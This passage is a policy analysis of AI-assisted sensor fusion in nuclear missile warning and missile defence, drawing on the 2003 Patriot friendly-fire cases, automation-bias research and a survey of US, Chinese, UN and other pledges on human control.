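Letting several models vote is one possible safeguard. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if half of each model's errors come from causes that make all three wrong at once, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time.

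Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten models from several developers, and all ten relied most on text. Replacing only the text reduced accuracy by an average of 19.5 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the video and almost nothing for the sound. A vote among these models would probably be wrong whenever the text was wrong.

Missile defence contractors could easily create the same problem. They may train their networks on the same government simulations, because there is little other data. If those simulations make every warhead tumble unrealistically, networks from three companies could all select the same wrong object.

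### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computers classify what its radar detects and show the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Fox News reported that they also appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, which would mean two of the eleven targets they destroyed were friendly.

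The best-documented case involves a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, a missile defence crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both men on board the Tornado.

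The computer's rules for recognising such a missile were too broad. They covered many types of missile from around the world, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent, according to the ministry's summary as copied in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*. The British board of inquiry thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

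Those rules also counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. So when the crew checked for a reply, they were probably repeating a test the computer had already used, rather than adding a second source of evidence. The check could not expose a failure of the aircraft's IFF equipment. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally.

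The battery was also operating on its own because of a problem with its communications equipment, which FlightGlobal calls "autonomous mode". The crew launched the missile, according to the ministry's summary, so the term does not mean that the computer fired by itself.

American investigators found that the crew had followed their procedures and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). British officials put more blame on the procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules for opening fire were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. The Register (2004) cites the official finding that the American troops were inexperienced and relied heavily on technology.

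The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. In a separate incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, described similar errors in which operators' screens showed ballistic missiles that did not exist. Sometimes these were friendly aircraft.

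The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004. SpaceNews reported that the board found the military had given the system too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The board also criticised the inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. It called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

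Better sensor fusion might therefore have saved the Tornado. The case does not involve an infrared sensor or a neural network, and the full American report remains secret. But the case shows that a human decision can add little protection when the crew has almost nothing to go on except the software's assessment.

### Do military operators trust machines too much?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. The Tornado crew may not be a good example, because they had little contrary evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) measured the bias directly in an experiment comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries.

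Each participant looked at ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. The shape of the wings and tail showed which it was. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answers. They were told the advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers randomly made some of the advice wrong.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led cadets to change to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for civilians. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Counting only rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

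Cadets had also done much better in practice, with 77% of their answers correct compared with 52% for civilians. The civilians did little better than a coin toss, so part of their switching in response to advice may have been sensible. But the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would mean that distrust was a bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure looks doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was no advice to reject. Cadets received AI advice in 44% of all rounds, which works out at about 520 easy rounds, and the analysis covers 516.

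The experiment offers some reassurance about trained officers, but it differs from missile warning in important ways. The cadets could check the advice by looking at the picture again, they knew the advice might be wrong, and nobody's life depended on the answer. The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act because a machine gives no alert, which is how automation bias would contribute to a missed detection.

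Warning officers might be more vulnerable to this kind of error because their equipment is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.

People can also wrongly reject software output that is correct. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

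### Too little time to check

A computer can compare large amounts of data in five seconds, but new evidence cannot arrive that quickly. One of the old American warning satellites would not have completed another scan in that time, while a warhead moving at 7 km per second would have travelled 35 km.

An operator who needs 10 seconds to check each object would take almost 17 minutes to check 100. A missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes, so a system that tries to hit many missiles during boost cannot have a person check every target. Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that Golden Dome's space-based interceptors would leave no time for a human decision on each shot. They want officials to decide in advance who may increase automation and which targets the system may attack without human approval. Otherwise, an adversary might learn what makes the system switch to automatic operation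 and provoke the switch.

Faster software would make less difference in nuclear warning, because cutting the processing time from a minute to five seconds would not bring an intercontinental missile over a radar's horizon any sooner. If the faster result led officials to decide before the radar could report, they would lose the protection of the second sensor.

### The case for automation

Software can still help with much of the work. Agahi argues that analysts may struggle to keep up with the growing volume of satellite, radar and intelligence data. Software could filter out false tracks, compare a plume with those of known missiles, and look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor.

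The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 support the last of these ideas. A program that continuously compared the warning screens with the raw sensor data could have flagged the mismatch within seconds, perhaps soon enough to prevent the bomber alerts of June 1980. It would have needed a separate connection to the sensors, but not AI.

Faster filtering could also give leaders more time. If officers took an average of 3.5 minutes to assess a possible threat and software cut that to 30 seconds, leaders would gain three minutes. That would matter most for a missile launched from a submarine near the coast.

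Software also has the advantage of applying the same criteria at every site and at any hour, while a tired officer may not. But if the criteria are wrong, every site with the same software will make the same mistake, as other Patriot batteries might have done with a descending Tornado.

The argument for automation is strongest when a false alarm does little harm. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn civilians within seconds of a radar detection without a person approving the alert. It follows rules written in advance and rehearsed against thousands of real launches. Nuclear warning systems have no such record of real attacks, and a false nuclear alarm could do far more harm than a needless siren.

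The industry's case for automated fusion in missile defence is mainly about speed. Mark Walter, an executive at a defence contractor, wrote for Federal News Network that a delay of a few seconds in tracking or sharing data can cause a defence against hypersonic weapons to fail. He is probably right about the last moments of a weapon's flight, but his company benefits from spending on such systems, and his article gives no evidence that automated fusion would choose the right target.

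### Showing the evidence separately

The simplest remedy is to display each sensor's classification beside the combined score, so that an operator can tell whether the sensors agreed on "decoy, 90%". Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs for reducing automation bias prompt people to verify the machine's output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

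Software that mixes radar and infrared features at an early stage may have no separate radar result to display. *MER-DG* (2026) used video and sound recordings of people in kitchens to train a network so that the part handling each input worked better on its own. The combined network then lost less accuracy than a standard one whenever the researchers corrupted or removed an input.

Separate radar and infrared assessments suit missile warning, where officers may have several minutes to compare them. They would be much less useful to an operator facing 100 objects at once, and a kill vehicle has nobody on board to read them. Engineers could still use them after a test to find out why the software chose a particular object.

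### Letting the software decline to answer

Software could also refuse to name an object when the evidence conflicts, but it is hard to set the threshold for refusing. In the experiment by Al Nazi and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 declined to answer most often when all three inputs were wrong, but it also declined 18% of the time when only one was wrong and people could still find the answer. VideoLLaMA2 declined only 2.5% of the time when one input was wrong and people could still find the answer, but it answered most of the questions that nobody could have answered correctly.

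Missile-warning software can decline to answer and leave the question to an officer, and usually it should. In missile defence, declining to choose a target lets the warhead through, so designers have to set a default in advance, such as firing at both objects or saving the interceptor for a later object.

### Alarms for conflicting data

The software could sound an alarm when the sensors disagree. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the sensors against each other and switching to a backup mode if one degrades badly, but they did not test either idea. Dempster's measure of conflict could trigger the alarm, but it does not reliably show when the sensors' data have been combined badly.

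The alarm would also have to account for what each sensor should be able to detect. Otherwise every real intercontinental launch would set it off for several minutes, until the missile rose above the radar's horizon, and operators would soon learn to ignore it. No conflict alarm would help if both sensors misidentified a disguised warhead in the same way.

### Separate software for each sensor

For missile warning, keeping radar and infrared data independent would require separate computers, communication links and classification software, preferably trained on different data. Officers could then compare two assessments, and a single programming error could not have corrupted both.

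This conflicts with the new projects' aim of bringing all the data into one place. Gopalaswamy and Dant warn that a decision layer owned by one contractor could become a single point of failure. They propose open interfaces and a neutral company to connect everyone's equipment. This would make it easier to replace a faulty part, but all the data would still pass through one decision layer. A small independent system that only compares raw sensor reports with the final display would be cheaper than duplicating everything and would catch the kind of fault that occurred in 1979 and 1980.

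### Drills with planted errors

Training may reduce automation bias, but the West Point experiment cannot prove it. The cadets had chosen a military career, knew more about AI than the civilians, and took part three years after them. These differences, rather than training, could explain the gap between the two groups' results.

If people trust a machine more when it rarely fails, drills should include failures. Instructors could make the software label a decoy as a warhead with high confidence, exclude a working radar as faulty, or display an attack that the sensors have not detected. Drills should also include cases where the software is right and the operator's first impression is wrong, or crews will learn to reject all of its output.

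Such drills carry the risk that a simulated attack will reach the live warning system, as one did in the United States in November 1979. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate centre. Realistic drills would need the same separation, including from any AI software that keeps learning from the data it receives, because it might otherwise learn from a simulated attack as if it were real.

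## Do the rules on human control cover sensor fusion?

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons as their armed forces adopt AI. Most of these promises cover only the decision to launch, not the software that combines radar and infrared data into a warning. But a leader deciding whether to launch may have little to go on besides that warning.

### American law and policy

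*Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, in section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, begins with Congress's opinion that AI could "strengthen the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks". But Congress wanted particular care taken that AI did not put the country's most critical strategic assets at greater risk.

Congress then stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and it listed three: the way weapons function, the validation of messages "from command authorities", and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

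All three concern weapons or the orders leaders give to the forces, not the warnings that leaders receive from sensors. If software wrongly reported an attack and the president believed it and ordered a launch, people could validate and carry out that order as the law intends.

The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning while keeping human judgement over the use of nuclear weapons. The text gives only limited support for the claim about early warning, because the security of a warning network could mean little more than keeping hackers out. But the section doesn't forbid AI from combining sensor reports, so Encode is right about its practical effect. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the next year's defence act contained nearly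 two dozen more provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption.

The Biden administration had promised more in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Telling the president that an attack is under way is plainly part of informing that decision. But the review was a statement of policy, not a law, so a later administration can drop the pledge without asking Congress.

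The Pentagon also has a directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to give operators clear feedback on the system's status. The directive would apply to missile defence software that selects a target and fires at it, but not to missile warning software, which does not attack anything.

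Even in missile defence, the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It also exempts some supervised systems, such as those that protect a base or ship from sudden attack, from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. A space-based interceptor defending a whole country would not obviously qualify.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

Two statements on human control of nuclear weapons cover the decision to use them, but not how a warning is produced. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). India's delegate, Manish Tewari, told the United Nations in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear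 weapons, as News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The main source for what they agreed is the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it in a television interview the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions: that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI), and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

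The first version might cover missile warning, since judging that a launch is an attack is arguably a military decision. The second would let software make that judgement as long as a person ordered the response. It is also unclear whether shooting down a missile would count as a major operation. This matters for interceptors that must fire too quickly for anyone to approve each shot.

No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).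 The 2024 statement covers less, but both governments put it in writing.

Britain and France have a broader policy, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Like the American review of 2022, this seems to include warning. But "involvement" is a weak requirement, because an officer who reads a combined result from a screen and passes it on is involved, even with no means of checking it.

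Russia's position is harder to establish. Its published doctrine refers to "reliable data" of an attack but does not specify whether people or software must judge the data reliable. In the procedure that Podvig reconstructed, the country's leaders confer before anyone issues even a preliminary command. This practice is a form of human control, but Russia has not publicly committed to it.

### The UN resolution

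On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demanded human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not by themselves initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

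This is wider than a promise about launch decisions. The Assembly was also concerned that AI could give flawed or misleading outputs and shorten the time available to respond, and both dangers arise before anyone makes a decision. But the resolution does not name early warning. Many specialists, including Hayes, treat early warning as part of nuclear command and control, though a government that disliked the resolution could interpret its scope more narrowly.

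The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from the Singapore research school RSIS. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

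In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) quotes an American objection to a companion resolution on military AI in general. The US delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The same fear may also explain its vote on the nuclear text, but it does not explain why Britain and France opposed a demand that seems close to their own policy. They may have objected more to outside scrutiny of their command systems than to human control itself, but that is a guess.

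The Assembly also asked meetings of treaty members to work out common understandings. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was an obvious place to do this, but it ended in May without consensus, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

The clearest wording on early warning systems comes from countries without nuclear weapons. At a conference in December 2026, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control and warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, WPXI reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

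| Rule or pledge | What people must control | Does it reach warning software? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | No | US law |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions that inform or execute that decision | Yes, in principle | Policy of the previous administration |
| Pentagon directive 3000.09 | Use of force by autonomous weapons | No, but it reaches missile defence | Internal Pentagon rule |
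| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political statement |
| Trump-Xi talks, 2026 | "Any military decisions" or "major" operations | Unclear | Spoken account, no published text |
| British and French policy | Actions that inform or execute decisions | Yes, in principle | National policies |
| Indian statement, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | National position |
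| UN resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications | Probably | Not binding, opposed by six nuclear-armed states |
| Ban treaty declaration, 2026 | The same systems and early warning | Yes | No nuclear-armed state took part |

### Is control of the launch enough?

There is a good argument for concentrating on the launch decision, because a false warning does not kill anyone unless somebody acts on it. A person who can refuse to launch can stop an error from any source, including one that no rule covers. A leader can also consider facts that no sensor measures, such as Khrushchev's presence in New York during the false alarm of 1960.

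A rule that covered all warning software would be hard to write. Computers have processed missile warnings since the first early-warning radars, and nobody could combine thousands of satellite readings by hand. Requiring a person to approve every step would also take up minutes that leaders need. The narrow promise has the practical advantage that China and the United States were both willing to make it.

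The opposing argument is that a government could fully automate the job of the officer who assesses the warning and still keep a promise that a human will decide whether to launch. The president would then be the first person to judge whether the attack was real, perhaps with three minutes to do it. A single combined score would not show the president whether radar and infrared agreed.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. This would be a form of automation bias, which a right to overrule the machine does little to prevent.

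The second argument seems stronger for missile warning. The officers who rejected the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 had the authority to do so, but they needed direct sensor data to know when to use it. The United States requires data from two types of sensor before officers declare high confidence. Although nobody wrote this requirement with AI in mind, it does more to address contradictory sensors than any of the pledges on AI. However, it is a military procedure that the government can change without telling the public, and it is unclear whether a single score computed from both kinds of data would satisfy it.

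The first argument is weaker for missile defence, because there may be no human decision to protect. The important questions there are who sets the rules for automatic fire and how realistically the Pentagon tests them.

### Hotlines and launch notices

When sensors conflict, the country that supposedly fired the missile may know whether it is real. Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963, but a denial sent over it would be weak evidence. If a government that has not attacked always denies attacking, and one that has attacked denies it nine times in ten, then under Bayes' rule a denial shifts the odds towards a false alarm by a factor of only 10 to 9.

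A hotline message is more useful when it includes details that sensors can check. If a government reports that it has fired one missile by accident and gives the launch site and direction, radar can confirm whether there is one missile on that path.

Advance notice is better still, because the sender commits to the details before any alarm. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. The agreement is separate from New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, so it did not lapse when New START expired in February 2026. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices.

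An attacker could send a false notice to disguise a first missile as a test, but the disguise would fail as soon as radar tracked a second missile or showed that the first was heading outside the announced impact area. Warning software should therefore compare each track with the notice rather than ignore every announced launch.

Launch notices also have to reach the people watching the screens, and Norway's apparently did not in 1995. The American system for notifying crews, set out in the instruction that Hayes examined, sorts domestic and cooperative launches by whether sensors are likely to detect them and whether they could trigger a report. Research rockets have their own category, for launches that the sensors are not expected to detect but might.

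More than 140 countries, but not China, have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002 that also covers space launches. The eight understandings that China published after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 do not include launch notices (China Military, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

### The joint centre that never opened

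In addition to launch notices, which describe what a country plans to do, the United States and Russia planned to share what their sensors detected. American and Russian officers tried this at a temporary centre in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments worried that computer date errors might cause false warnings. In June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Officers from both countries would have worked there together, using data on missile and space launches from each country's warning system.

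The centre never opened. The two governments disagreed first over taxes on American equipment and liability for accidents, and later over American missile defences. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev returned to the idea in 2009, again without result.

Such a centre could have helped during the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. Russia could not check the radar report with its own satellites, but an American infrared satellite should have detected the plume and placed the launch on the Norwegian coast instead of at sea. Russian officers at the centre could have passed that on within minutes.

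The data would have been much less convincing if Russia suspected an attack by the United States, because the United States would have been supplying the data. The centre would therefore have been most useful for identifying research rockets, launches by other countries and falling debris. That would still have been a substantial benefit, because these have caused several of the known false alarms.

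Fusion software would also have to avoid counting an American satellite report twice if it came back as part of a Russian track. Labelling each report with the sensor that produced it would prevent this.

### Sharing the procedures

Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states show each other their procedures for assessing a warning. He calls this a "necessary and minimum starting point" for meeting their legal duty to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. His main reason is that these states lack a common vocabulary. Many terms in the American instruction are unique to Strategic Command, and adversaries and even allies may not know them.

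For example, analysts usually use "strategic warning" to mean a longer-term sign that an enemy may act. The instruction defines it as notice, probably from intelligence, that hostilities may be imminent, received minutes to days or longer before they begin. Two officers discussing a "strategic warning" over a hotline could therefore mean quite different things.

Sharing procedures could also make an opponent's reaction to a false alarm less frightening. When an American airborne command post took off in response to a false alarm in June 1980, a Soviet officer might have thought it was preparing for an attack. Knowing the rule behind the take-off would have given the officer a reason to see it as a precaution.

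Governments have reasons to refuse. An attacker who knew exactly what officers needed to see could try to imitate it, or blind the one sensor that would confirm a real attack. Some governments also want others to remain unsure whether they would launch on warning. A written procedure also does not prove that officers would follow it in a crisis.

These objections apply mostly to thresholds and sensor coverage, and less strongly to definitions, the sequence of conferences, and the rule that one sensor type is not enough. The United States has already released much of the information on these last three in the censored copy of its 2011 instruction, so sharing that part would add little risk. The release did not cover AI, and a useful exchange today would also include whether officers still see each sensor's report separately.

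Such an exchange could now take place within the dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin announced at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their statement gave no timetable and, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), set out no steps for managing those risks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

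Past talks give grounds for doubt. The Arms Control Association notes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The United States broke off its separate talks with Russia on strategic stability after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

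Crisis communication may be an easier place to begin. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a mechanism for all three countries at the summit, but the leaders announced no agreement on one. In September, China and the United States had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's published list does not specify what counts as an incident, so it is uncertain whether either side would use the channel to report a fault in its warning software. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".
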